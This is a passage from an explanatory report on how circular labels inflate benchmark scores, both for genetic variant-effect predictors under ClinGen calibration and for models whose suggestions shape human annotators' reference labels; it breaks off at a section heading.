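The 2015 rules let predictors provide only supporting evidence, and only if all the tools a laboratory consulted agreed. They set no score cutoffs, so laboratories often used the ones developers recommended. *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations* (Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) found that these could be badly wrong. At the recommended cutoffs, SIFT flagged 50% of the rare variants in a large population database as damaging and CADD flagged 65%, although only an estimated 4.4% were pathogenic.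 A CADD score of 20, the recommended cutoff, was moderate evidence that a variant was benign.

The team replaced these cutoffs with calibrated ones. For each of 13 predictors, they sorted 11,834 ClinVar variants by score and moved a narrow window along the scale. They compared how often pathogenic and benign variants scored within each window, then corrected for pathogenic variants being far more common in ClinVar than among rare variants in general. This gave a likelihood ratio, the factor by which a score in that window changes the odds of pathogenicity. To be cautious, they set each cutoff using the less favourable end of the estimate's confidence interval.

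Under this scheme, a score of at least 0.644 from the predictor REVEL is supporting evidence for pathogenicity, 0.773 is moderate and 0.932 is strong. Strong evidence adds four points, whereas predictors could previously add only one. BayesDel, MutPred2 and VEST4 also reached the strong level. Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, applied the method to three newer predictors, AlphaMissense, ESM1b and VARITY, which all reached the strong level as well.

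This policy is reasonable for patients, because if a high REVEL score is strong evidence, treating it as weak leaves people without a diagnosis that the evidence supports. ClinGen also tells laboratories to choose one tool before they see its scores, so that they can't pick whichever gives the answer they expect. A variant with four points still needs other evidence to get a definite label. PM1, which covers variants in critical regions of a protein, overlaps with what predictors measure, so PM1 and PP3 together cannot exceed four points.

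The new cutoffs also flag few variants. Stenton, Pejaver and colleagues examined the genomes of 300 people with suspected rare diseases in *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* (2024). The median person had about 75 rare missense variants in disease genes, and only one of those reached the strong level. The main clinical worry, raised in *Calibration of variant effect predictors on genome-wide data masks heterogeneous performance* (2024), is that a cutoff can be right on average but wrong for a particular gene. ClinGen's method allows separate cutoffs for genes with enough labelled variants.

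The extra weight causes a different problem for benchmarks, because many more labels can depend on the predictor. When PP3 was worth one point, it could lift a variant to likely pathogenic only if the other evidence totaled exactly five points. When it is worth four, it can do so if the other evidence totals two to five points. Many variants are candidates for this change. Of the ClinVar variants that Stenton and colleagues found to have strong PP3 evidence, between 63% and 79%, depending on the predictor, were still uncertain or had conflicting classifications.

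*Identification of novel variants in carbamoyl phosphate synthetase 1 gene* applied the new PP3 weights to 328 ClinVar missense variants in CPS1, a gene whose faults can cause ammonia to build up in the blood. The number of likely pathogenic variants rose from 15 to 31, and two more variants were reclassified as pathogenic. More than half of the 33 positive labels would then depend on the extra weight. If one predictor supplied all of that weight and its true sensitivity were 80%, it would flag about 12 of the original 15 variants and all 18 of the new ones, giving a measured sensitivity of 91%.

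The change also weakens a common defence of newer predictors. AlphaMissense did not train on ClinVar's labels, which protects it from some forms of training overlap. But once laboratories use AlphaMissense for PP3, its scores help determine which variants get a definite label, and later tests on those variants will favour it.

Circular labels can affect the calibration itself. If the earlier predictor, which flags 80% of pathogenic variants, also wrongly flags 10% of benign ones, its true likelihood ratio is 8. If 300 of every 1,000 benign variants need its BP4 point to get a label, the 30 of those that it wrongly flags stay uncertain and drop out of the benchmark. Of the 970 benign variants that remain, 70 are wrongly flagged, or 7.2%. With the inflated sensitivity of 85.1%, the measured likelihood ratio is 11.8, almost 50% higher than the true one. Anyone who set cutoffs from these data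 would accept weaker scores as strong evidence, and the resulting labels would enter the next calibration.

Pejaver and colleagues checked their cutoffs on 9,114 variants that were new to ClinVar in 2020, but this check could not rule out such a bias, because laboratories had classified the newer variants under the same rules. Stenton and colleagues state that the calibration assumes predictors had no major role in the labels. That seems a fair approximation for labels from 2019, because PP3 was decisive for about 9% of the positive cases in the expert panels' data. Wilcox's team also found that REVEL and VEST provided moderate evidence on variants whose class did not depend on PP3 or BP4, so circular labels alone can't explain the higher weights. The assumption will be much harder to defend for labels that laboratories assign under the new weights. Bergquist and colleagues, who reused the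 2019 data, list potential circularities among their study's limitations.

### Allele frequency

Labels and predictors can also share evidence without either depending on the other. The most important example is allele frequency, or how common a variant is in a population. A variant that is much more common than a severe disease is unlikely to cause it, and the 2015 rules use frequency as evidence both for and against pathogenicity. PM2 adds points for a variant that is absent or very rare. BS1 subtracts points for one that is more common than expected for the disease, and BA1 alone is enough to classify a very common variant as benign.

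Labels depend even more on allele frequency criteria than on predictors. *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,441 variants from 39 ClinGen panels. Without PM2, 747 of the 1,813 likely pathogenic variants that had used it (41%) became uncertain, compared with 24% for PP3 in the earlier study. Without BA1 and BS1, 302 of 380 likely benign variants (79%) became uncertain. The classification of the CYP1B1 variant in the worked example depended as much on its PM2 point as on its PP3 point.

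Many predictors also use population data, either by taking allele frequency as an input or, like AlphaMissense, by training on variants seen in the population as stand-ins for benign ones. Livesey and colleagues point out that such a predictor has in effect already seen much of the benign test set, because laboratories used frequency to decide which variants were benign. The label and the predictor can be wrong about the same variants even when the label doesn't depend on any predictor's output. For example, a harmless variant found in only one family is rare enough to gain a point under PM2, and a predictor that uses frequency may also score it as more likely to be harmful.

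This makes it hard to interpret the gain from frequency in benchmarks, such as the rise in the best AUROC from 0.88 to 0.92 in the CAGI test. Part of the gain is real, since frequency is good evidence about disease. Another part may arise because laboratories consulted the same frequencies when they made the labels, and the AUROC alone can't separate the two.

ClinGen's calibrations limit this overlap. Pejaver and colleagues turned off the frequency option in BayesDel and recommended that laboratories use tools that don't draw on frequency directly, to avoid counting the same fact twice for one patient. They also excluded variants with a frequency of 1% or more, which removes the easiest benign cases. But this filter doesn't remove every label based on frequency. The expert panel for CDH1, a stomach cancer gene, applies BS1 from a frequency of 0.1%, so a variant at 0.5% could pass the filter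 even though its benign label came from its frequency.

### The draft revision of the rules

ACMG, AMP, ClinGen and the College of American Pathologists are preparing a new version of the rules, v4, which adopts the points system. It was still a draft in July 2026, when ClinGen reported further changes to the trial calculator in *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026). ClinGen warns that the calculator is not for clinical use. According to Laner, the revision is meant to prevent double-counting, but it also lowers the weight of evidence needed for a likely benign label.

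The second change could make some benign labels much more circular. Under the 2015 combinations, BP4 at the supporting level needs at least one other benign criterion to make a variant likely benign. In the draft, a total of −1 is enough. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues asked clinical laboratories to classify 30 variants under the draft. One missense variant became likely benign at −1 on predictive data alone, and two did so on population data alone. For the variant classified on predictive data, 42% of the curators disagreed with the class they had reached under the draft rules. If the predictive data consisted only of a software score, such a label would directly copy the predictor's output.

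Another missense variant in the trial became likely pathogenic with eight points, also from predictive data alone. The predictive data category probably covers more than software scores, since ClinGen's current recommendations let a predictor add at most four points.

The revision could also make circular labels easier to find. ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a draft data format, would record each line of evidence behind a classification and its points. Anyone building a benchmark could then subtract the predictor's points and recompute the class. Wilcox's team did this by hand-picking the criteria from the panels' records. Pejaver and colleagues have asked ClinVar to also store the raw score and the exact version of the tool, so that users could see which predictor each label had favoured.

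## Which benchmark designs gave fairer comparisons in genetics?

Geneticists have tried two ways of making comparisons between predictors fairer. One keeps the clinical labels but filters or rebalances them. The other replaces them with measurements from laboratories or from volunteers. The main designs deal with different faults:

| Design | Type 1 overlap (same variants) | Type 2 overlap (same genes) | Circular labels |
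|---|---|---|---|
| Labels newer than the predictor | Mostly removed | Remains | Remain |
| Equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants in each gene | Remains | Removed | Remain |
| Labels that do not depend on PP3 or BP4 | Remains | Remains | Mostly removed |
| Laboratory measurements, scored protein by protein | Removed, unless the predictor trained on them | Removed | Mostly removed |
| Volunteers' traits, scored gene by gene | Removed | Removed | Mostly removed |

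### Labels newer than the predictor

For the CAGI challenge, Rastogi and colleagues used variants that first received a clinical label between November 2021 and April 2023, after the teams had submitted their predictions.

However, a variant may have been published long before its classification date. Brusgaard (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, studied ACVRL1, a gene whose faults cause a blood vessel disorder. Some variants with a classification date of 2025 or later had been in the literature since 2006. Brusgaard therefore also dated each variant by its first appearance anywhere, which cut the test set from 72 variants to 35. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in the CAGI data, since developers could have found some of the labels in papers or specialised databases before the cutoff.

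A bigger problem with a time split is that the labels are newer than the predictor, so the predictor can influence them. A laboratory that classified a variant in 2022 could have looked up its REVEL score first. Rastogi and colleagues concede that this may have inflated the results of the tools that laboratories used, and of related tools. They dropped the "likely pathogenic" and "likely benign" variants, but this does not remove the predictor's influence. In the expert-panel data from the previous section, 11% of the "pathogenic" variants would have been classified as only "likely pathogenic" without PP3.

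A test avoids both faults only if laboratories assign the labels after developers fix the training data and before anyone can look up the scores. For REVEL, that period ended years ago. AlphaMissense meets the condition in the CAGI data because it never trained on clinical labels and its scores came out in September 2023, five months after the last CAGI label. Laboratories therefore could not have inflated its AUROC of 0.88 by consulting its scores, but the AUROC could still be inflated if AlphaMissense shares errors with older tools that they did consult.

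In another CAGI comparison, every predictor scored higher when the pathogenic variants came from ClinVar than when they came from the Human Gene Mutation Database, which collects them from research papers. Laboratories that submit to ClinVar follow rules that count predictor scores as evidence, so circular labels could produce this difference. But AlphaMissense also scored higher with ClinVar, and no laboratory had used it. The CAGI team suspects that the research literature contains false positives, which would explain a rise across all tools. The predictors also ranked similarly with both databases, so the choice of database probably did not favour particular tools much.

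### Balancing genes and allele frequencies

A predictor tested on new labels can still exploit information about a gene. The gene-balanced subset of the CAGI data prevents this, but it contains only 2,140 variants from 504 genes. The other 1,611 genes were presumably left out because their new labels were all pathogenic or all benign.

Balancing makes AUROC estimates less precise. With about four variants per gene, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.88 rises from roughly 0.003 on the full set to 0.008. An error of that size is still small enough to detect a large drop in one predictor's score. But several leading predictors scored within a few hundredths of each other on the full set, and the smaller set ranks them less reliably.

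Livesey and colleagues describe two alternatives in their guidelines for developers. Benchmark builders can exclude every gene that a predictor trained on, along with related genes, but this leaves little to test a clinically trained predictor on. Or they can score predictors on each gene separately and compare the results, so that knowing which gene a variant is in doesn't help.

The CAGI team also varied the allele frequency of the benign variants. Of the four leading predictors that use frequency as an input, three (BayesDel, MetaRNN and ClinPred) did markedly worse when the benign variants were very rare, though MetaRNN and ClinPred still beat most predictors. BayesDel comes in versions with and without frequency. The version with frequency scored 4% higher on the full set, but the version without it did better on the rarest benign variants. Clinicians mostly need to tell rare harmless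 variants from rare harmful ones, so scores on the full set overstated the benefit of using frequency.

### Labels that stand without the predictor

To address circular labels, Wilcox and colleagues kept only variants from the expert panels' records that would have had the same class without PP3 or BP4. This left 167 pathogenic and 70 benign variants, which they used to test REVEL, VEST, FatHMM and MPC.

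Such a filter can work well. In the example from the previous section, a predictor with a true sensitivity of 80% scored 85.1%. Removing the variants that needed PP3 leaves 700, and the predictor flags 560 of those, or 80%.

However, a filter can't restore variants that the predictor kept out. When BP4 pushed 20 of the 700 variants into the uncertain class, the measured sensitivity was 87.0%. Filtering out the labels that needed PP3 lowers it only to 82.4% (560 of 680). Recovering the true 80% would also require reclassifying the uncertain variants without BP4 and adding those that qualify.

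The tools may also have trained on some of the 237 variants, which Wilcox and colleagues say researchers still need to rule out. The team also tried 22 combinations of cutoffs for each tool, chose the best, and reported its performance on the same variants. This makes the results somewhat optimistic even if every label is independent.

*The Performance of In Silico Prediction Tools for Variant Curation* used a larger set from ClinGen: the 629 pathogenic variants that did not need PP3 and 384 benign ones. Each benign variant met at least one benign criterion at the strong level or above, such as being too common in the population. The set therefore reduces the influence of predictor scores on the labels but not the influence of allele frequency. The team could not apply such a filter to BRCA1, BRCA2 and ATM, three well-studied cancer genes, because public records did not show which labels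 depended on predictors.

When nobody has recorded the criteria behind the labels, researchers may test models on only the best-supported labels. Brusgaard did this for two models of ACVRL1 variants, one of which used only protein structure and evolutionary conservation. The other added allele frequency and the scores of established predictors, including REVEL and CADD. Because laboratories may have used REVEL or CADD to assign the labels, the second model was at risk of circularity. Brusgaard retested both models on the 117 of 311 labelled variants that had a ClinVar rating of at least two stars or a published laboratory test that agreed with the label.

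| Model | AUROC on all 311 variants | AUROC on the 117 best-supported variants |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and conservation only | 0.954 | 0.930 |
| With established predictors and allele frequency | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| AlphaMissense | 0.983 | 0.974 |

The second model's lead over the first grew from 0.025 to 0.065 with the stricter labels. It should have shrunk if circular labels had inflated the second model's score and the stricter labels were less circular.

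The second model may still benefit from circularity, because the stricter labels may be no less circular. ClinVar gives two stars when several laboratories agree, and they may agree because they all consulted REVEL. Rastogi and colleagues raise the same possibility about the 47 two-star variants in their data, on which nearly every predictor improved. The ACVRL1 subset also contains only nine benign variants, each accounting for 11% of the AUROC, so misranking a single one could produce a larger gap than Brusgaard observed.

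### Laboratory measurements instead of clinical labels

A deep mutational scan is a laboratory experiment that measures the effects of thousands of variants of one protein, for example by tracking how well cells carrying each variant grow. Its scores do not depend on clinical labels, and most of the variants have never been seen in a patient.

Livesey and Marsh (2025), in *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification*, compared 97 predictors with scans of 207,460 variants in 36 human proteins. To limit any advantage from training, they removed every variant listed in ClinVar or in gnomAD, a database of variants found in the general population. Within each protein, they then calculated the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely a predictor's ordering of the variants matches the scan's.

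Missing scores complicate such comparisons, because a tool that skips the difficult parts of a protein looks better than it is. In the CAGI data, for instance, the predictor EVE gave no score for 37% of the variants, and 23 of 26 predictors did better on the variants that all of them had scored. Livesey and Marsh dealt with this by calculating a pairwise win rate:

1. For each protein, take two predictors and keep only the variants that both of them scored.
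2. Give a point to the predictor whose scores correlate better with the scan.
3. Divide its points by the number of proteins on which the two met. A predictor that beats a rival on 27 of 36 proteins has a win rate of 75% against that rival.
4. Average its win rates against all rivals.

CPT-1 had the highest win rate, at 92.8%, followed by AlphaMissense at 90.7%. Small differences like this mean little, because a win rate doesn't measure the size of each win and depends on which predictors are compared. AlphaMissense beat CPT-1 in their direct comparison, but CPT-1 ranked first because it beat the other leading predictors more consistently.

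Livesey and Marsh then ran the same kind of contest on clinical data, to see whether the scans were a good guide to clinical performance. For each of 819 proteins, they measured how well a predictor separated ClinVar's pathogenic variants from gnomAD variants that ClinVar did not list as pathogenic. They had enough scores to include 83 of the predictors, and sorted them by exposure to human data:

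| Group | What its predictors had seen | Number in the scan test | Correlation between win rates on scans and on clinical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical-trained | Pathogenic or benign labels, directly or through a component tool | 53 | 0.839 |
| Population-tuned | Variants found in the population, but no clinical labels | 6 | 0.994 |
| Population-free | Neither | 38 | 0.978 |

For predictors not trained on human variants, performance on the scans strongly predicted performance on clinical data. The relationship was even stronger for population-tuned predictors, but that result rests on only six of them. Clinical-trained predictors were less consistent. SNPred and MetaRNN, both in this group, ranked first and second on the clinical data but 13th and 18th on the scans.

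### How much of the gap is circularity?

Livesey and Marsh attribute most of this gap to circularity, in which they include training overlap. Overlap is probably the larger cause, because they didn't try to remove training variants from the clinical test. Pathogenic labels that rest on PP3 may also have widened the gap, but the comparison can't separate the two effects. Gene-level shortcuts didn't contribute, because the researchers scored each protein separately.

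The lower correlation is weak evidence by itself, because a correlation depends on how much the predictors in a group differ from each other and would stay high if overlap had helped all of them equally. The direction of the gap is more informative. Predictors trained on clinical data tended to win more often on the clinical data than other predictors with similar win rates on the scans.

Real skill could have the same effect, because a predictor trained on patients' variants might learn something about disease that the scans don't measure. A scan measures what a variant does in one experiment, whereas disease also depends on the tissue and on how the altered protein causes harm. Livesey and Marsh think this is possible but unlikely, for three reasons.

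They point first to VARITY, whose developers trained it on clinical labels but took unusual care to limit bias. Both versions of VARITY had the same balance of scan and clinical results as the population-free predictors. If training on clinical labels improved real predictive skill, VARITY should have benefited too.

This is their best argument, but it is weakened because VARITY was also trained on deep mutational scans. Livesey and Marsh left out the proteins in those scans when they scored it, but they had conceded in *Updated benchmarking of variant effect predictors using deep mutational scanning* (Livesey and Marsh, 2023) that VARITY might have learned features that scans have in common. That would raise its win rate on other scans and could hide a real gain on the clinical data.

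The other two reasons are weaker. AlphaMissense also came close to the population-free pattern despite its exposure to allele frequencies, but it was never trained on clinical labels, so its results can't be used to measure the effect of such training. CPT-1, which was trained without human clinical or population data, beat 38 of the clinical-trained predictors on the clinical test, but this doesn't explain why the remaining few did better.

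The CAGI data provide a better test because the variants were new. Livesey and Marsh note that, among predictors that do not use allele frequency directly, the top three on the gene-balanced subset were AlphaMissense, ESM-1v and EVE. None of the three was trained on clinical labels, and they also did better on the scans than any other predictor in the CAGI study. If training on clinical labels had added much real skill, at least one tool trained that way should have kept its lead.

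Some of MetaRNN's strength on clinical data may be real, because it reached an AUROC of 0.92 on the full CAGI set, where it could not have memorised the labels, and remained among the better predictors on very rare variants. Knowledge about genes and laboratories' use of similar tools could also have contributed to that strength. Rankings based on scans are fairest to predictors that were not trained on clinical labels, and may underrate some predictors trained on them.

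### Traits of volunteers

In *Benchmarking computational variant effect predictors by their ability to infer human traits*, Tabet, Kuang and colleagues (2024) tested 24 predictors on data from people instead of proteins. They used UK Biobank, a large British health study, and chose 140 gene-trait pairs that earlier research had linked through rare variants, including pairs with LDLR, a gene that affects cholesterol. For each pair, they measured how well the predictors' scores for participants' rare missense variants matched the trait, such as a person's cholesterol level or use of the cholesterol drug atorvastatin.

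Many of these variants were probably in some predictor's training data, but that gives the predictor little advantage because participants' cholesterol levels do not depend on any predictor's score or laboratory's label. Scoring predictors on each gene separately also removes the advantage of learning from training data which genes cause disease.

AlphaMissense was best, or statistically tied for best, on 132 of the 140 pairs. This count can exaggerate its lead, because a predictor counts as tied whenever its difference from the leader is not statistically significant. Across all pairs, AlphaMissense was not significantly better than VARITY. The team repeated the test on 116 of the pairs in All of Us, an American study in which more than half the participants identify as racial or ethnic minorities. There, AlphaMissense and REVEL were each best or tied for best on 110 pairs. The overall rankings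 in the two studies agreed fairly well (Kendall coefficient 0.75).

Predictor outputs still affected this benchmark through the choice of pairs. Some of the earlier studies had used predictors to decide which variants to count, and they were more likely to find a link if the predictor worked well for that gene. Those predictors then had an advantage on the pairs they had helped to find. Tabet and colleagues report that AlphaMissense, ESM1b, ESM-1v, MutPred2 and VARITY were not used to select the pairs. REVEL is not on that list, so its tie for first place deserves more caution. The American data can't rule out this possible bias, because they cover the same pairs.

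The trait results agree closely with the laboratory ones. Livesey and Marsh found a correlation of 0.93 between a predictor's win rate on the scans and the number of traits on which Tabet and colleagues had ranked it best or tied. The two designs have different weaknesses, so their agreement is good evidence that the broad ranking is right. It doesn't show where to set cutoffs for clinical use, because both studies compared only how predictors order variants.

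### When laboratory measurements stop being independent

A scan may measure the wrong property. One common method records how much protein is in the cell, so a variant that leaves the protein stable but useless looks harmless. In their 2023 benchmark, Livesey and Marsh found that different assays of the same protein had a median correlation of only 0.54. Some scans separated disease variants from harmless ones extremely well, and others poorly. Averaging over many proteins reduces the effect of a bad scan on the overall ranking, but it does not help someone who needs a predictor for one gene.

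The choice of scans also depended partly on the predictors. When a protein had several sets of measurements, Livesey and Marsh used the set with the highest median correlation with all the predictors, so that a few unusual predictors would not decide the choice. But this rule favours measurements that agree with the typical predictor, so a tool that is right where most others are wrong may be underrated.

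Developers now use scans too. Five of the 97 predictors in the 2025 comparison had trained on them, and Livesey and Marsh excluded the relevant proteins from those predictors' results. Indirect use is harder to exclude. The developers of ESM-1v chose it from several candidate models because its scores correlated well with scan data, although they did not train it on scans. The model did slightly better on the scans than its clinical results would suggest.

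Clinical laboratories also use scans as evidence. Allen, Rowlands and colleagues (2026), in *‘Truthsets’ for clinical validation of large-scale functional assays*, set out recommendations for British cancer genetics laboratories. They note that under the forthcoming v4 rules a scan could add up to eight points, enough by itself to make a variant likely pathogenic. If laboratories use scans this way, some clinical labels will come directly from scans, and agreement between scan-based and clinical rankings will be weaker evidence that either is right. This can't have had much effect on the 2025 comparison, because its clinical test covered 819 proteins and its scan test covered only 36.

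A scan can also gain clinical weight partly by agreeing with predictors, if predictor scores helped to classify the variants used to check it. Laboratories check a scan against variants of known class before relying on it, but they often have too few benign missense variants for this. Allen and colleagues recommend adding "proxy" benign variants, which researchers classify systematically from population data and predictor scores.

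Using predictors to choose the benign variants in these reference sets may make a scan look more accurate than it is. The chosen variants are probably the more obviously harmless ones, which may be easier to classify than the benign variants a scan is used on in practice. Allen and colleagues argue that mistakes in the reference sets can only make a scan look worse, which is true of random mistakes but doesn't account for this selection.

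Allen and colleagues advise laboratories to filter out classifications made using functional data, so that scans aren't tested on labels based partly on their own results. Ideally, laboratories would also use only ClinVar labels from before the scan's publication. But they think a routine date cutoff could be too strict, because it would discard every recent label, including those made without the scan.

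### Disclosing the training data

Benchmark builders can remove training overlap only if they know what data each predictor was trained on. Livesey and colleagues therefore ask developers to publish every training variant. Naming a database is not enough, because databases change and researchers process them differently. For a combined predictor, the list should include the variants used to train its component tools. Developers should also disclose any allele frequencies and scans they used. Such a list is needed even for models trained only on protein sequences, because some benchmarks use variants from other primates as benign examples, and these may be in the model's training data.

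The guidelines strongly advise against training on private or commercial data that developers cannot fully disclose. The heart disease benchmark described earlier had this problem with REVEL and FatHMM. Some developers have also argued for restricting access to their scores to keep them out of other predictors, where they could confuse later tests. Livesey and colleagues accept that this can happen but consider restricted access worse, because it prevents the independent tests that would reveal the problem.

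Even if developers disclosed every variant they trained on, circular labels would remain, because a list of training variants does not show which scores a laboratory consulted. Only the laboratories and databases can supply that information. Rastogi and colleagues say clinical databases must document the evidence behind each classification if future tests are to be unbiased.

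## How do labels change when annotators see a model's suggestion?

People who label text and images for AI research often start with a label that a model proposes for each item, then accept or edit it. Researchers call this pre-annotation and use it mainly to save time. A laboratory that consults a variant predictor, by contrast, weighs the predictor's score against other evidence.

Estimates of how much time a model's suggestions save annotators vary widely. *AnnoABSA* (2026), which introduces a tool for marking opinions in text, found that a language model's suggestions cut the time per example from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) reports a time saving of about 65%. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), a study of a scheme for labelling meaning in sentences, suggestions saved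 little time but led annotators to produce more annotations, and more varied ones.

In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), an annotator corrected a parser, a program that marks how the words of a sentence depend on each other. Over nine rounds of correcting its analyses of medieval Latin, the time per sentence fell from 2.57 minutes to 0.50, and the share of words corrected fell from 54.3% to between 14% and 18%. The correction rate could have fallen because the parser improved or because the annotator came to trust it more, and the rate alone can't distinguish the two.

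### Anchoring

Anchoring is the pull of a suggestion already seen on a person's own judgement. When the answer is a number, psychologists measure the pull as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first estimates 40%, sees a suggestion of 60% and settles on 50% has given the suggestion a weight of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) cites an average weight of about 0.3 in earlier research, and 0.54 for family doctors who assessed cancer risk with an AI's help. In the paper's own experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. The experts did better overall with the AI, but in about 7% of cases they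 gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

Following good advice is sensible, and it usually improves the label. The trouble for evaluation is that reviewers catch some mistakes much more easily than others. A wrong but plausible suggestion often survives and becomes the reference label, and the model later scores a point for it. Let a be the model's true accuracy, u the share of its wrong suggestions that reviewers let through, and o the share of its right suggestions that they wrongly change. If reviewers' labels then serve as the reference,

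measured accuracy = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)u

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and reviewers let through 30% of its mistakes (u = 0.3) but never wrongly change a correct answer (o = 0). Its measured accuracy is then 86%. When o is zero, the formula is the same as the copying formula from the first section, with u in place of c. If reviewers also wrongly changed 7.5% of the correct suggestions, measured accuracy would return to 80%, but at least 12% of the labels would be wrong.

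### Two parsers and three sets of labels

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) is the clearest demonstration of how showing annotators a model's output affects the ranking of models. Five trained students at MIT worked on 360 sentences written by learners of English. For each sentence, one student marked the grammar from scratch and a second reviewed the result. Two others each corrected the output of a different parser, Turbo or RBG, without being told where it came from. The team scored both parsers against all three sets of labels, counting a word as correct if the parser had found both the word it depends on and the type of relation.

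| Reference labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers tie on labels made by people, but each leads by three to four points on labels corrected from its own output. Each also gains two to three points on labels corrected from the other parser's output.

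Higher scores could mean that the parsers had led people to better labels. To check, the fifth student ranked the competing labels without knowing their source. When one parser's label differed from both the human label and the other parser's, the student preferred the human label 74% to 85% of the time. Each parser's lead on its own labels therefore came largely from mistakes that reviewers had let through. When both parsers agreed on a label that differed from the human one, the student's preference was much closer to even (52% to 58%), so part of the gain that each parser made on the other's labels may have come from better labels.

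Overall, the judges preferred the human labels in 57% to 64% of disagreements. This contradicts a 1993 experiment for the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically labelled English text. That experiment found that correcting a program's output was faster than labelling by hand and produced more consistent, higher-quality labels. Builders of German, French and Arabic collections adopted the method.

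### Language models and subjective labels

Anchoring can have a larger effect when the task has no clear right answer. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowd workers to label themes in recorded community conversations. The main dataset was 200 quotes from New York about health and vaccination during COVID-19, with 20 possible themes. Five workers read each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. A control group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, as text marked as coming from an AI, or already highlighted in the form, and one more group saw suggestions from Llama 3.1.

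The team measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 when scored against the control group's labels, but the same output averaged 0.79 when scored against labels from workers who had read its suggestions as text. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same kind of comparison.

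Without suggestions, majorities of workers applied 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, they applied 81% to 87%, depending on the group, so telling workers that an AI was the source can't have made much difference. The substance of the results changed too. The control group applied the theme "Basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes, while workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19. Workers took longer with suggestions, at 66 to 91 seconds per item compared with 54 without, but they also had to rate the suggestions.

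The experiment shows that the labels moved towards the model, but not that they got worse. The workers agreed only weakly or moderately with each other, so the majority vote of five workers is a noisy standard, and GPT-4's low starting score partly reflects that noise. Its suggestions may also have pointed out themes that workers had overlooked. But defending the assisted labels on these grounds requires separate evidence that GPT-4 labels the quotes better than the workers do.

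A test set built with GPT-4's suggestions would probably also favour Llama over a model that resembles GPT-4 less, because Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's raw labels but 0.44 against the control group's labels.

### Which mistakes reviewers miss

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) chose a task with definite answers. They asked 2,784 crowd workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The researchers had written these suggested figures themselves, which let them control the mistakes. Each worker saw ten tables, and the team scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

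Workers caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of figures that broke the task's rules about what to count. At these rates, if a model is right 80% of the time and reviewers leave its correct answers alone, its measured accuracy would be 83.6% if all its mistakes were misspellings and 93.8% if they all broke the rules. Assisted labels therefore inflate a model's accuracy most when its mistakes take expertise to spot. Difficult items can also lower a model's measured accuracy. On one table the suggestion was right, but recognizing this required knowing a reporting convention, and only 21% of workers answered correctly.

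Beck and colleagues randomly varied three features of the task. Later performance did not depend on whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, or on whether the most accurate tenth of workers would earn a bonus. The third feature was whether workers who rejected a figure had to type in the correct one. With this requirement, workers rejected fewer figures, so they let more mistakes through but also spoiled fewer correct suggestions. The paper's abstract stresses the harm, but accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (68% against 66%) and no different in the regression analysis. The tradeoff is still bad for a test set, because both changes raise the model's measured score. Many annotation tools create the same tradeoff, because people can accept a label with one click but must do more work to change it.

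Workers with a more favourable view of AI missed more of the wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Fewer than half of the participants answered the survey on attitudes, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between people may explain the link. Recruiting sceptics would also have a drawback, because they rejected more correct figures. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so some of the mistakes that workers missed may be ones they would have made on their own.

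### What the knee X-rays can show

In the knee X-ray study by Baltay and colleagues, described in the first section, an AI assistant significantly raised students' accuracy against a public repository's labels, but not against a new panel's labels on the 27 images that the panel could settle. The assistant had trained on the same repository, so it may have learned the repository's mistakes, and students may have scored higher by repeating them.

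The detailed results give little support to that explanation. The panel reversed the repository's label on five images. The assistant had made the same mistake as the repository on two of them and disagreed with the repository on the other three. Under the repository's labels, students' answers that followed the assistant on these five images counted as correct 51 times and as wrong 101 times. On the 27 settled images, the gain was not significant with the repository's labels either.

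Most of the gain came from the 23 images that the panel considered borderline. On those images, seeing the assistant's answer moved 116 decisions to the repository's label and 26 away from it. The assistant had probably learned the repository's cutoff between a healthy and an arthritic knee and passed it on to the students. The changes are an improvement only if that cutoff is in the right place.

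The panel is too unreliable to settle the matter. Before conferring, its three members had a kappa of 0.18 on the five-grade scale and 0.38 on the yes-or-no question (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Their grades also indicated more arthritis on average than the repository's grades. Of the 27 settled images, 21 were positive, so a student who answered "arthritis" every time would have scored 77.8%.

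The lack of significance also depends on which test is used. The students in the AI session had answered each item once before they saw the assistant's opinion. Between those answers and their final ones on the 27 images, 61 answers improved and 40 got worse, which is just significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had also picked the images so that the assistant was right on exactly 70% of them, with its errors split almost evenly between missed disease and false alarms. The study therefore shows that the choice of reference labels can change a conclusion about assistance, but it is poor evidence that circular labels were the reason.

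### Where suggestions help

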